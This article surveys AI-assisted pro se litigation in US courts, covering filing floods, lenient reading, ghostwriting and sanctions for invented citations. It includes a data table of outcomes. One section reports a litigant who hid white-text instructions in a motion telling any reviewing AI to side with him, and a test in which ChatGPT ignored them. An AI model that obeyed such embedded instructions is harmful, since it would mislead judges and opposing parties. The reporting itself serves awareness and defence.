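Prefiling orders, which restrict a person's future filings, tend to come late. A man named Menze challenged his Minnesota county's authority to tax his property in five lawsuits, and judges dismissed the first four. In the fifth, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota restricted his future filings but didn't make him pay the defendants' costs. In California, one way to become a "vexatious litigant" is to lose five cases without a lawyer within seven years, not counting small claims. This test mainly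 counts cases that have ended, so someone whose agent files five weak lawsuits in a week can usually keep filing until judges have dealt with them. The state circulates the names of people under prefiling orders to its court clerks.

Judge Schiltz ordered that any further filings from Donald Sauve would be "shredded without any additional notice," TechSpot reports. Sauve is the Minnesota man who sued for $275,000 over his divorce and submitted 50 more filings after the court dismissed his first complaint. The court had no jurisdiction over the case, a problem that better drafting could not fix.

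Shredding filings saves more work than a prefiling order, because nobody has to read the next request. But an order to shred them needs an exception for a notice of appeal, which goes to the same clerk's office. The sender also gets no feedback, so an agent that arranged printing and postage would record a successful delivery and wait for a docket entry that never came.

### Cheap claims

Arbel expected something like the recent rise in filings. He argues that the legal system has always depended on friction to limit the number of cases, and that AI removes friction at every stage. A tenant can use AI to learn that the mold in her basement may be her landlord's responsibility, and then to write the demand letter and the complaint.

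Arbel uses the term "legal thermostats" for the fees, pleading standards and other doctrines that courts or legislatures usually tighten when there are too many cases. For example, a surge in prisoners' lawsuits in the early 1990s led Congress to require prisoners to complete their prison's grievance process before suing. Such changes reduce the number of cases, but they also make good cases harder to win. He fears that people who can finally afford to sue will have fewer rights to enforce.

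Fees illustrate the problem. Suppose a plaintiff has a chance p of winning an amount V, the fee is F, and drafting costs D in money and time. If the winner gets the fee back, suing pays when

p × V > (1 − p) × F + D

A person with a 10% chance of winning $5,000 has a claim worth $500 on average. If drafting costs $300 and the court charges a $400 fee, which she recovers if she wins, her expected cost is $660, so she doesn't sue. If an agent cuts the drafting cost to $20, her expected cost falls to $380 and she sues. A court could deter her by raising the fee to $600, which would bring her expected cost to $560.

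The higher fee would still not deter a plaintiff with a 1% chance of winning $100,000, because that chance is worth $1,000 and would cost about $614. It might stop someone with a 90% chance of recovering $700 in unpaid wages, who would gain on average by suing but would first have to find $600. A fee waiver would help if that person were poor enough, but it would also remove the fee for a poor person with a hopeless claim.

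Stricter pleading standards don't have this problem with cash. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a federal complaint has needed enough facts to make the claim plausible. Arbel compares this to "proof of work," because someone who works to write a detailed complaint probably believes in the case. He cites research finding that the change had little effect except on people without lawyers. An agent can write the detail in minutes and may invent some of the facts, so a detailed complaint is now weaker evidence of a strong case.

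The evidence so far is less worrying on this point. Cohen-Sasson found a higher dismissal rate for complaints with signs of AI. This is imperfect evidence, but it gives no sign that chatbots are getting weak claims past the plausibility test. The main burden of these claims is the time judges spend reading them.

Doubling the number of judges would help, but Arbel considers it politically unrealistic. He proposes instead that courts use AI, both to manage cases and inside judges' chambers, so that they can handle more cases without narrowing anyone's rights. He admits the tools are unreliable but thinks this is a reason to start testing them before the surge arrives. An AI system that sorted motions or found the one new argument in a 60-page filing could save a lot of time, and its mistakes would do limited harm if a judge still read the original before ruling. A judge who read only the AI's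 summary could miss a good claim in a badly organized filing.

Measures that limit everyone's filings would also affect people like Amr Abouelmagd. He and his ex-wife took a cross-border custody dispute from a federal court in Brooklyn to the Supreme Court without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). ChatGPT helped him write his many motions and objections, and the number of documents he filed would not have distinguished him from Sauve. But in December 2025, Justice Sonia Sotomayor ruled for him on an emergency motion.

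For that reason, orders against individuals seem better than higher fees or stricter standards for everyone. Such orders burden people for their own conduct and can leave a route open for a good claim. Their weakness is delay, which courts could reduce by limiting how many motions a party may have pending at once, with exceptions for emergencies. The limit would not shut anyone out of court and would also apply to lawyers' agents.

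### Instructions hidden in a filing

When a court uses AI to read filings, people have a reason to write for the software. In a survey that Williams cites, more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research.

Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit accusing New York Bariatric Group of privacy violations and discrimination, suspected that his judge was using AI. On July 24, 2026, he filed what he called a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default," according to Ifrah Law. It contained instructions in 3-point white type, which a person would not see on a white page but software would read as ordinary text. The instructions directed any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it and help reverse a clerk's denial of an earlier motion. Putting instructions for an AI system in a document it reads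 is called prompt injection.

Elliott's hidden instructions had no effect because the court didn't use AI to review filings. Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reviewing the docket on paper, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026). He ordered Elliott to show cause why he should not be sanctioned and warned him about concealing text. Elliott hid text again anyway, including a greeting and a link to a SpongeBob video on the morning of the hearing. He told the judge that the instructions were an "audit" of the court's AI systems and the later messages were jokes. The judge didn't believe the first explanation and thought the second made no sense in a case with such serious allegations.

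The AI rule Connecticut had adopted six weeks earlier didn't fit what Elliott had done. Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* quotes Judge Spader's explanation that the duty to verify applies to an AI system's output, whereas Elliott had tampered with the input. The judge therefore relied mainly on the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, since the other side could neither see nor answer it. He also cited a Brazilian case in which, according to Alston & Bird, the court's own AI tool had detected the hidden instructions.

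On August 6 the judge took away Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott's case continues, but he must now bring his papers to the clerk's office in person, so an AI agent can't submit them for him. The judge called the restriction "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct," QLS Proctor reports, and expressly allowed Elliott to keep using AI to prepare filings if he verifies the results.

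404 Media reported the case in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Elliott told the publication that a clerk may scan a paper filing, and that pale gray text could survive the scan. That is a fair point, although white text would vanish in printing. The sanction is still a good one because it removes the easiest way to hide text and requires a trip to the courthouse for each filing, which should also reduce the number of filings.

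404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against him. When asked about the hidden text, it said it had noticed the instructions and ignored them. This was only one test of a crude attempt, and a subtler instruction might work better.

Hidden instructions may endanger laypeople more than courts. Judge Spader warned that an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report could contain them. If the collection company's motion did, the woman in the debt case might get a chatbot summary that left out her best defense. She would have no reason to doubt the summary, and unlike a judge, she has no staff to read the original.

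Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, had raised the general problem earlier in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, where he asks whether court software sometimes takes in one document while the judge reads another. He adds that a mismatch may be innocent, because the process that makes scanned pages searchable can leave stray text behind. Alston & Bird suggest copying a PDF's text into a plain text editor, where white type becomes visible. The woman could do this in a minute if she opened the company's motion herself. But if an agent that can file documents also handles her inbox, it may read the hidden text and act on it before she knows the motion has arrived.

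## How much leniency AI-assisted litigants get

Most of these rules give laypeople the same duties as lawyers. Judges still read laypeople's papers more generously, focusing on their substance, a practice called liberal construction. The practice developed when papers from people without lawyers usually looked amateurish. A chatbot's draft can look like a lawyer's work, so some judges and defense lawyers now question whether the person who files it should still get special treatment.

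### What a generous reading can fix

Courts' leniency toward people without lawyers comes mainly from prisoners' cases. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), an Illinois inmate claimed that having to sleep on the floor of a solitary cell with only blankets had worsened a foot injury and a circulation problem. The lower courts threw out his suit, partly because prison officials have wide discretion over discipline. The justices held his complaint to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers" and gave him a chance to offer evidence.

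The U.S. Supreme Court's *Erickson v. Pardus* (2007) applied the same standard to a Colorado prisoner, William Erickson. Officials had stopped his year-long hepatitis C treatment because they believed he had turned a missing syringe into drug equipment. He wrote that this was endangering his life. An appeals court found the claim too vague because he hadn't distinguished the harm caused by stopping treatment from the harm caused by the disease. The Supreme Court found that he had written enough even by the ordinary standard, and that the appeals court's error was worse because he had no lawyer. The ruling came two weeks after the first of two decisions that raised the standard for federal complaints. The Court has never defined liberal construction, and some lower courts are more generous than others.

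A court that reads a self-represented litigant's filings generously can still dismiss the case over a missed procedural step. A prisoner named McNeil sued the federal government in March 1989 over alleged medical experiments, but the law required him to take his claim to the relevant agency first. He submitted the claim four months later, and the agency denied it on July 21. He then had six months to start a new suit. In August he sent the court a letter enclosing the denial and asking to begin properly, but he didn't file a new complaint. In *McNeil v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) held that he had sued too early. The justices wrote that they had "never suggested" that courts should relax procedural rules in ordinary civil cases for people without lawyers.

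The Supreme Court did not decide whether the lower courts should have read McNeil's August letter generously and treated it as a new suit. One appeals judge thought he had clearly tried to refile. The line between reading a filing generously and excusing a mistake is therefore not very sharp, and McNeil may have lost his case because of where the lower courts drew it.

Suppose the man in the student loan case never answered, and the clerk entered his default. Three weeks later he files a paper titled "Appeal," saying that he was in the hospital and has receipts for $4,000 in payments. The judge can treat it as a motion to set aside the default, because that is effectively what he is asking for. But if he never mentioned any phone calls, the judge cannot add a claim that a debt collector harassed him by phone. If the judge did, he would be acting as the man's lawyer, and the other side would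 have to answer a claim the man never made.

Relabeling a paper can also hurt the person who filed it. In 1994 a federal prisoner, Hernan Castro, asked for a new trial, and the court treated his motion partly as a habeas motion, a challenge to his conviction under a different law. When he filed a real habeas motion three years later, the courts counted it as his second, which needed special permission. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Castro v. United States* (2003) that judges must warn a prisoner before they relabel a motion as a habeas motion, and let him withdraw it or add to it. Justice Scalia thought courts should relabel motions only in exceptional cases, and objected that the new procedure did not let litigants insist on a ruling on the motion they had filed.

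Reading a filing generously is harder when an agent wrote it, because the judge is trying to work out what the litigant meant, and a litigant who hasn't read the filing may not have meant anything by it. The judge's best guess could commit the litigant to a step she never wanted. A warning like the one in *Castro* would reach her through the docket, and an agent that handles her court notices might answer it for her. No court seems to have faced this situation yet.

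### Is AI plus leniency an unfair advantage?

Judge Vernon Oliver, who later struck Jesse Andre's motion, raised the concern in *Roark v. American Airlines* in July 2025. Five people had sued Joseph Freeman, accusing him of bombarding them with hateful and threatening messages, which he denies. He missed a March 3 deadline to answer, the clerk entered his default, and he filed an opposition on May 27. Law360's *Pro Se Party Given 'Benefit Of The Doubt' After Conn. AI Filing* (2025) reports that the judge found "phantom cases and nonexistent case law" in his filings, though Freeman denies using AI.

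The judge said that AI may give self-represented people an "unfair advantage," since courts already give them special treatment. He still set aside Freeman's default, "with some hesitation," because courts resolve doubts about defaults in favor of the person who missed the deadline and Freeman seemed to have heeded an earlier warning about AI.

Lawyers who defend companies make the same complaint more forcefully. The blog Product Law Perspective calls the combination of leniency and AI "a perfect storm" and says courts should treat everyone equally. The law firm Akerman suggests that courts may narrow the leniency and points out that defendants have to respond even to frivolous filings.

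Liberal construction, the generous reading judges give to filings by people without lawyers, helps mainly when a filing is unclear, so it helps less the better a chatbot drafts. It could still help a complaint that is fluent but short on facts, because a judge might give a layperson the benefit of a doubt that a lawyer wouldn't get. But the higher dismissal rate for AI-written complaints in Cohen-Sasson's data gives no sign of this.

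Freeman's default is a better example of how AI assistance and leniency can add up. His opposition named the right legal standard and invoked the appeals court's preference for deciding cases on their merits, which is roughly what a lawyer would have argued. He also got some leeway for not having a lawyer, although his opponents said in June that he still hadn't answered their complaint. But that preference protects people with lawyers too, so his lack of one was probably only part of the reason he succeeded.

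AI-assisted filings can cost opponents money. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach, cited fictitious cases in a motion in his suit against an Oklahoma school district. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026), the district asked for $7,000 to cover its work on that motion. But liberal construction didn't cause this expense, because the district would have had to check and answer the motion even if the judge had read it as strictly as a lawyer's.

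David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, argues in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026) that the opponent is also often a bank, a corporate landlord or the government. He thinks policymakers should compare an imperfect tool with what people would have without it, which for many is no help. A chatbot narrows the woman's disadvantage against a collection company that files thousands of similar suits, but it hardly puts her ahead.

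Apart from any leniency in how judges read their filings, people without lawyers may get more protection for their chatbot records than people who have lawyers but consult a chatbot on their own. In February 2026 a Michigan federal judge let a woman who was suing without a lawyer keep her ChatGPT records from her opponent because they were work product, meaning material prepared for a case. The ruling gave her only the kind of protection her opponent's lawyers have for their own notes. A New York federal judge refused to protect a defendant's conversations with Claude, partly because he hadn't used it at his lawyer's direction.

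### A polished paper without legal judgment

People who want to keep the leniency argue that good prose doesn't give a layperson legal judgment or access to legal databases. Andre's motion supports the point about judgment. The table of errors that Oliver compiled in *Andre v. Warden* shows that the motion asked for liberal construction but cited a 2025 decision that doesn't support that request, when *Haines* was the obvious case to cite. The motion also relied on *Mayle v. Felix* to argue for leniency toward late amendments. A lawyer who had read *Mayle* would be very unlikely to cite it for that, because the Supreme Court refused in that case to treat a self-represented prisoner's late amendment as timely.

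Jonah Perlin of Georgetown's law school points out in *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) that litigants have long copied from form books. He says chatbots differ because their text can look convincing even when it is wrong. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, told a conference that she now sees "better pleadings" from people without lawyers. She also recalled a brief that "seemed to make a lot of sense" but cited cases that didn't exist.

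Liu and colleagues cite a Colorado appeals decision, *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024), on the point that laypeople lack commercial databases and often don't know that AI invents cases. Free tools expose most invented cases, so lacking a database is a weak excuse for citing one. It is a much better excuse for relying on a real case that a later court overruled, since a litigant would need a paid citator to be sure the case was still good law. Not knowing that chatbots make up cases was a fair excuse in 2024. It is less convincing now, and it is no excuse for a litigant whose judge has already told her that they do.

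It therefore makes sense to separate leniency in how a judge reads a filing from leniency about its citations. A judge can keep reading AI-assisted papers for their substance, because the litigant may still not know which facts matter or what to call her motion, and still insist that every case she cites exists.

### Lawyers who write in secret

Courts have had a similar argument about ghostwriting, in which a lawyer writes a paper for someone who files it as a self-represented litigant. In *Johnson v. Board of County Commissioners* (1994), a federal court in Colorado condemned ghostwriting because the client would get a generous reading for a lawyer's work while the other side faced stricter scrutiny. The court also worried that the lawyer would escape Rule 11 by not signing. A Kansas federal court later described ghostwriting as a "deliberate evasion" of lawyers' responsibilities.

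The American Bar Association, the largest organization of US lawyers, disagreed in its 2007 Formal Opinion 07-446. It saw no unfair advantage, reasoning that a judge would notice good help and that bad help would gain the client nothing. It therefore concluded that a lawyer could help without telling the court, unless the client made a statement attributable to the lawyer that no lawyer had been involved.

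The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, cited that opinion in 2011 when it chose not to discipline a ghostwriter. But a year later it denied the usual leniency to a man whose wife, a lawyer, had written his briefs. Oliver explains that district courts there have followed the later ruling, so a client may lose the leniency even if the ghostwriter goes unpunished.

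Help from AI is like help from a lawyer in two respects. If judges are generous because the writer lacks training, someone with a very capable legal agent needs less generosity, like the man whose wife was a lawyer. This will apply to more people as the tools improve. A litigant who lies about getting help also misleads the court whether the help came from a lawyer or from software, and this was a large part of Andre's trouble.

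The comparison with ghostwriting lawyers is weaker on accountability. A ghostwriting lawyer has a license and professional duties that anonymity could help them evade, but a chatbot has neither, and the litigant who signs its draft vouches for it under Rule 11. The bar association's reasoning also assumes that a judge can tell from a filing whether the help was good. Scanlon's experience suggests that this is no longer true. Because a fluent brief is now weak evidence that anyone competent worked on it, fluency is not a good reason to withdraw leniency.

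A rule that AI users lose their leniency would also be hard to enforce. Judge Oliver first suspected outside help because Andre's papers were "unusually well-written and formatted" for someone without a lawyer. He then spent almost four months on the question, even consulting archived copies of a paralegal company's website, and still didn't know who had drafted the motion. A court can investigate like this occasionally, but not in most of its self-represented cases, and signs of AI now appear in 72% of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara. The rule would also give litigants a strong reason to hide their use of AI.

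### A warning first, usually

No judge in 2026 seems to have refused to read a filing generously simply because the litigant used AI. Judges have instead reacted to false citations and to how litigants behaved once someone pointed out the errors.

First offenders often get only a warning. In *Al-Hamim*, the Colorado court declined to punish a self-represented man whose brief contained invented cases, but warned that it might do so in future. According to Liu and colleagues, a North Carolina bankruptcy court acknowledged in *In re Bryant* (2025) that people without lawyers stand to benefit most from AI. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, imposed no sanction on a man who had attributed invented quotations to two cases. He denied using AI, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts*. The court gave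 him "a basic reminder" that "accuracy and honesty matter" and sent his case back to the lower court, so he didn't lose the appeal over the false quotations.

Judges sometimes have practical reasons, as well as sympathy, for warning a litigant instead of imposing sanctions. Judge Roumel, for example, declined to sanction a plaintiff partly because his claims failed for lack of jurisdiction anyway and the defendant hadn't asked for sanctions, according to a list of AI orders kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

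Courts usually treat a second offense more harshly. In *In re Mitchell*, a Connecticut bankruptcy case, the judge was lenient at first with a self-represented debtor, telling her to check her papers and sending her a copy of the district's notice on AI. She continued to cite cases that didn't exist. In November 2025, according to Ropes & Gray, the judge ordered her to attach a full copy of every authority she cites, with the relevant passages highlighted. The court will disregard any filing that doesn't comply.

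This is a good remedy, and more judges should use it early. It puts little burden on the litigant, makes her find each case, and gives the judge and the opponent the passage she relies on. Nobody has to establish whether AI wrote the paper, which matters because Freeman and the man in the Seventh Circuit case both denied using AI. An agent could satisfy the order without its user reading anything, or even attach a made-up opinion, as happened in *Mata*, but a judge can spot a fake more easily when the whole text is attached.

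Judges have less patience with people who don't admit their mistakes. Mealey's *Judge Strikes Briefs Of Pro Se Plaintiff After Finding AI Errors* (2026) describes a case in which a federal judge in Connecticut struck two filings by a man who had not properly acknowledged or corrected his AI errors. Brownfield asked a district judge to lift a small fine, arguing that precedent gives self-represented people "greater leniency", and lost in April 2026. It would have been hard for him to plead ignorance, because by then he had completed an $1,800 certificate program on hallucinations and ethical AI.

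New York's state courts have also set limits. A judge in Kings County (Brooklyn) wrote that a self-represented litigant "acquires no greater rights than any other litigant" (Soliman, 2026, *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*). Earlier, in March 2025, a New York appeals court let a man without a lawyer submit a recorded oral argument, but the judges stopped the video soon after it began because the speaker was an AI-generated avatar and he hadn't told them.

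Like Connecticut's federal judges, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia warns everyone in advance. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* tells people without lawyers that false citations could get their lawsuit dismissed.

### Help from the courts

People would need less leniency if courts made it easier to get court documents right, most simply by providing good forms. California's fill-in answer form already has the correct title and includes prompts for the defenses of the woman in the debt case, so a judge has little to reinterpret and a chatbot has less to write.

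A few courts now offer their own chatbots. The federal court for the Northern District of New York has Pro Se Pal, which answers questions about procedure and helps people prepare papers to defend a civil case, according to Soliman. It can't give legal advice, so it may be able to show a defendant how to list a defense but not tell her which to choose. Alaska's courts worked with a company called LawDroid on an AI assistant for people without lawyers.

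Alaska has also trained its clerks, librarians and help-center workers to accept that people use AI, to avoid talking down to them, and to point them to the court's own resources, Pierga reports. This seems sensible, because someone who expects a scolding is unlikely to show a clerk the chatbot's draft. But good staff are expensive, and courts have little money to spare.

Almost no one has measured the results of any of this. None of these courts appears to have published figures on whether people who use its tools miss fewer deadlines or keep more of their defenses. Soliman's survey of self-represented people who had used ChatGPT in real cases got seven responses. A court with a chatbot could test its effect by offering it to a random half of new defendants and comparing how many in each half file an answer on time.

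Engstrom's team at Stanford is working with the Los Angeles Superior Court on a tool to help defendants who never file anything. Many defendants in debt and eviction cases don't respond, and liberal construction can't help them if there is no filing to construe. The tool would check a company's request for a default judgment for legal errors before the court grants it. It could catch up to 10% of problematic judgments, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). Even if that projection is right, most of the bad judgments would remain, but the tool would apparently do much better than the current manual review. Defendants could benefit without a lawyer or a chatbot, and without even knowing about the lawsuit. In May 2026 the team was still building prototypes. Other courts may not be able to copy the result easily, because the country has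 about 14,000 local court jurisdictions with no standard technology.

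## Sanctions against self-represented users

A judge who finds an invented case in a self-represented litigant's filing usually issues a warning, but can also strike the filing, order the litigant to pay money or end the case. In federal court, this authority comes mainly from Rule 11 and the court's inherent power to protect its proceedings. The known sanctions all seem to involve filings that an agent drafted and a person submitted, so it is somewhat uncertain how courts would treat a filing that an agent submitted on its own.

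### How a judge imposes a sanction

Anyone who presents a paper to a federal court makes four certifications under Rule 11, each to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." They certify that the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They also certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and that its denials rest on evidence or on a reasonable lack of information.

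An opponent who thinks a paper doesn't meet the required standard has to serve a motion for sanctions on the litigant who filed it, then wait 21 days before filing the motion with the court. If the litigant withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent can't file the motion. A litigant who learns that her brief cites an invented case can therefore avoid the motion fairly easily. But an agent that only watches the docket would miss the motion, because it hasn't been filed yet. The motion usually arrives by post or email, and an agent that handles her email might argue with the opponent instead of withdrawing the brief.

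The 21-day period doesn't apply when the judge acts without a motion and issues an order to show cause. Because the litigant has no right to withdraw the paper first, some appeals courts require more than carelessness before a judge can sanction her this way, and the Second Circuit requires bad faith. Rule 11 limits any sanction to what will deter the filer and others in her position from doing the same. If the judge acted without a motion, a money penalty goes to the court, not the opponent.

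Courts can use their inherent power to impose sanctions where no rule fits. This power is broader than the rules but usually requires bad faith, meaning roughly dishonesty or an improper motive. *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis* (Berman, 2026) describes *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a March 2026 appeal in which the Sixth Circuit found that citing fake cases violated the rule on frivolous appeals. That rule provides only for costs and legal fees, so the court also used its inherent power to impose other sanctions.

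A layperson who sincerely trusted a chatbot's output would not normally be acting in bad faith, but a court can take milder steps without finding bad faith. In *Jackson v. Bok* (2025), a federal magistrate judge struck a motion under the court's inherent authority instead of Rule 11. The judge allowed the plaintiff to file it again but warned him that he might lose his claims if he submitted more invented quotations. Other judges cite several sources of authority at once. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi issued an order to show cause warning four lawyers that they faced sanctions under Rule 11, the local rules, inherent authority or some combination.

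### A reasonable inquiry by a layperson

An honest mistake can violate Rule 11. The leading case on people who aren't lawyers involved Business Guides, a company that planted small errors, called seeds, in its trade directories to catch competitors who copied its listings. In 1986 it sued a one-man company, claiming to have found ten of its seeds in that company's directory. The judge's law clerk spent an hour phoning the businesses and learned that nine of the ten listings were correct. Business Guides had made an honest mistake in compiling its list of seeds, but the trial court still dismissed the suit and ordered Business Guides to pay $13,865.66.

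In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a party who signs a court paper must meet an objective standard, so good faith doesn't excuse a failure to check it. The Court also recognized that what is reasonable for a client may differ from what is reasonable for a lawyer, particularly in legal research. The version of Rule 11 then in force made sanctions mandatory. Since 1993, the rule has allowed a judge who finds a violation to impose no sanction, but it still applies the objective standard.

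Judges have settled on a minimum standard for citations that applies to everyone. In an October 2025 order summarized by Ropes & Gray, Judge Roumel wrote that people without lawyers must at least "confirm the existence and validity" of the authorities they cite. In March 2026, a California appeals court held in *Sheerer v. Panas* that the state's case law against AI hallucinations binds self-represented litigants as well as lawyers, according to California Attorney's Fees' *First District Court Of Appeal Publishes Opinion Informing In Pro Per Litigants*.

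It is easy to check whether a case exists, but "validity" may also cover whether a later court overruled it. Under *Business Guides*, a layperson has a good argument that a judge should expect less of her than of a lawyer in checking whether a case has been overruled.

### What the database counts

Most information about these sanctions comes from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. Demir counted 2,203 cases on the list in October 2026, of which 1,264 (57%) dated from that year. The list had grown by about five entries a day since mid-May.

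The share of American cases involving self-represented people has barely changed. UNC Law Library put it at about 60% of 1,058 cases at the start of June. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 self-represented litigants among 1,492 American entries on October 12, or 59%.

Charlotin's list doesn't show that laypeople are more careless than lawyers, or how often AI-assisted filings go wrong. Calculating an error rate would require the total number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows. The list is also incomplete. It includes a false citation only if somebody notices it, a judge discusses it in a decision and Charlotin hears about it. It misses false citations in cases that settle first, and those that judges ignore without comment.

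Charlotin's count also runs higher because it includes a few decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and because the same litigant can appear several times. The database also has occasional coding mistakes. A researcher at Stanford CIS (2025) downloaded 117 American entries listed under lawyers and similar legal staff and had to remove three, because two involved self-represented people and one was a duplicate.

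### What happened to the people in it

An entry in the database is not necessarily a sanction. The table below counts the outcomes of the 100 entries that Charlotin dates from January 13 to 26 and from March 31 to April 8, 2026. Of these, 65 concern self-represented litigants, 33 concern lawyers, and the other two concern a judge and a prosecutor. Percentages add up to more than 100 because a few people had two outcomes.

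| Outcome | Self-represented (65) | Lawyers (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or admonishment | 31 (48%) | 7 (21%) |
| Paper or arguments struck | 4 (6%) | 1 (3%) |
| Order or recommendation to pay money | 4 (6%) | 5 (15%) |
| Case dismissed, or dismissal recommended or upheld | 5 (8%) | 1 (3%) |
| Referral to a lawyers' disciplinary body | Not applicable | 5 (15%) |
| Other order, such as an order to show cause | 7 (11%) | 11 (33%) |
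| Nothing recorded | 16 (25%) | 5 (15%) |

Twelve of the 65 self-represented litigants (18%) had material struck, had to pay or lost the case. This count includes recommendations that a judge still had to adopt. About half got a warning, and in another quarter of the cases the court apparently only noted the problem. An Alabama judge, for instance, noted that a plaintiff's filings cited nonexistent cases, but dismissed the suit for an unrelated reason.

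These are small numbers from less than a month of decisions. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of people who have to pay could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Three of the self-represented litigants faced orders to show cause that were still pending, so the final outcomes may be somewhat harsher.

The five dismissals need careful interpretation because courts dismiss many self-represented cases anyway. Only two of the entries give false citations or AI misuse as the reason. The other three filings may have had weak claims as well as invented cases.

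### From no penalty to a lost case

The mildest outcome is that the judge refuses an opponent's request for sanctions. In January 2026, a court considered such a request from a company being sued by a Florida man named Massetti, who had cited authorities that the court couldn't find. The court recommended against sanctions because he had no lawyer, had tried to correct the citations and had dropped the case. The same month, a federal court in Montana ordered a plaintiff, Dennis Thornton, to file a paper copy of every authority he cites, an order similar to the one in *In re Mitchell*. In Michigan, a judge refused to consider a "Legal Analysis Report" that a plaintiff had produced with ChatGPT.

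Monetary sanctions against self-represented people can be small. A federal court in California fined Hang Zhang $500 in January after an order to show cause. Oscar Brownfield, the Oklahoma wrestling coach, had to pay the same amount in March, and the court explained its reasoning unusually well in his case.

Brownfield had asked the court to sanction the school district's lawyers for making false claims. The lawyers replied that eight of the cases in his motion didn't exist, didn't contain the words he quoted or didn't support him. The court ordered him to show cause, and he admitted that he had used AI and had not checked the citations. In the ruling, which Berman quotes, the court found that this admission established a Rule 11 violation, because someone who doesn't check AI output has not made a reasonable inquiry, even when the court reads his papers generously.

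The court fined Brownfield $500 instead of the $7,000 that the district wanted. It considered $500, roughly the price of two hours of one defense lawyer's time, the least severe sanction that would work. It gave him credit for his candor, for the course he had taken and for promising not to use AI in that court again. Keeping that promise may burden him more than the fine, because he was preparing for trial, according to Bloomberg Government.

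(The court described the $500 partly as compensation for the district. That is a little odd, since Rule 11 lets a judge award an opponent's fees only on a motion, and this sanction followed the court's own order to show cause.)

A litigant's candor matters a good deal. A litigant named Kimmel had already been warned once to check his citations when a court found dozens of fake or misrepresented cases in his later filings. On November 19, 2025, the court ordered him to explain himself. Five days later he blamed editing errors and stylistic mistakes, not AI. The court found that he had violated Rule 11 and made him pay $2,900, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). That is nearly six times Brownfield's penalty, which seems reasonable because Kimmel filed more fakes, did so after a warning, and gave an explanation the court didn't accept.

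The best-known penalty against a layperson is the $10,000 that the Missouri Court of Appeals imposed in *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024). Molly Kruse had won a claim for unpaid wages against Jonathan Karlen, who appealed without a lawyer. Internetcases reports that only two of the 24 cases cited in his brief were genuine. The brief also lacked required sections and, according to Liu's *Pro Se Appellant Sanctioned for Citations to Fictitious AI-Generated Cases* (2024), a signature. Karlen apologized and said he had paid an online consultant to write the brief and hadn't known the consultant would use AI. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay Kruse the $10,000 as damages for having to defend against it.

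The sanction in *Kruse* was based on the power of Missouri's appeals courts to award damages for a frivolous appeal, not on Rule 11, which covers only federal trial courts. These damages are meant partly to compensate the other side, which helps explain why the sum is so much larger than Brownfield's. According to Legal Newsline, the same court ordered another $10,000 in June 2026, when it dismissed Terrina Boatner's appeal in a property dispute partly over AI-invented cases.

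Courts have also dismissed cases, which can be worse for the litigant than any of these payments. On April 6, 2026, the Oregon Court of Appeals dismissed Kelly Bartholomew's challenge to a decision by the state's Public Utility Commission because Bartholomew had submitted fabricated citations. Charlotin's entry lists three. A week earlier, a Minnesota appeals court had upheld the dismissal of *Rushing v. Rushing* for misuse of AI.

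Courts abroad face the same problem. In *Galang v. Canada*, decided on March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court of British Columbia struck part of a self-represented litigant's brief over one invented case. This was proportionate because the court left the rest of the brief in place. Two days later, a Québec court gave no weight to another litigant's AI-generated submissions. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) recorded its hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October, including cases involving lawyers as well as laypeople.

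### Lawyers pay more

The first famous sanction of this kind was against lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided on June 22, 2023, Judge Kevin Castel ordered two New York lawyers who had cited invented cases, and their firm, to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and each judge named on the fake opinions. He found bad faith mainly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after their opponents and the court questioned the cases.

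Eight days earlier, in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a court in Maine had treated a self-represented plaintiff more harshly, dismissing the complaint and ordering the plaintiff to pay the other side's legal fees. The entry lists two fabricated cases and one misrepresented exhibit or submission. Few people remember this case, perhaps because the plaintiff wasn't a lawyer.

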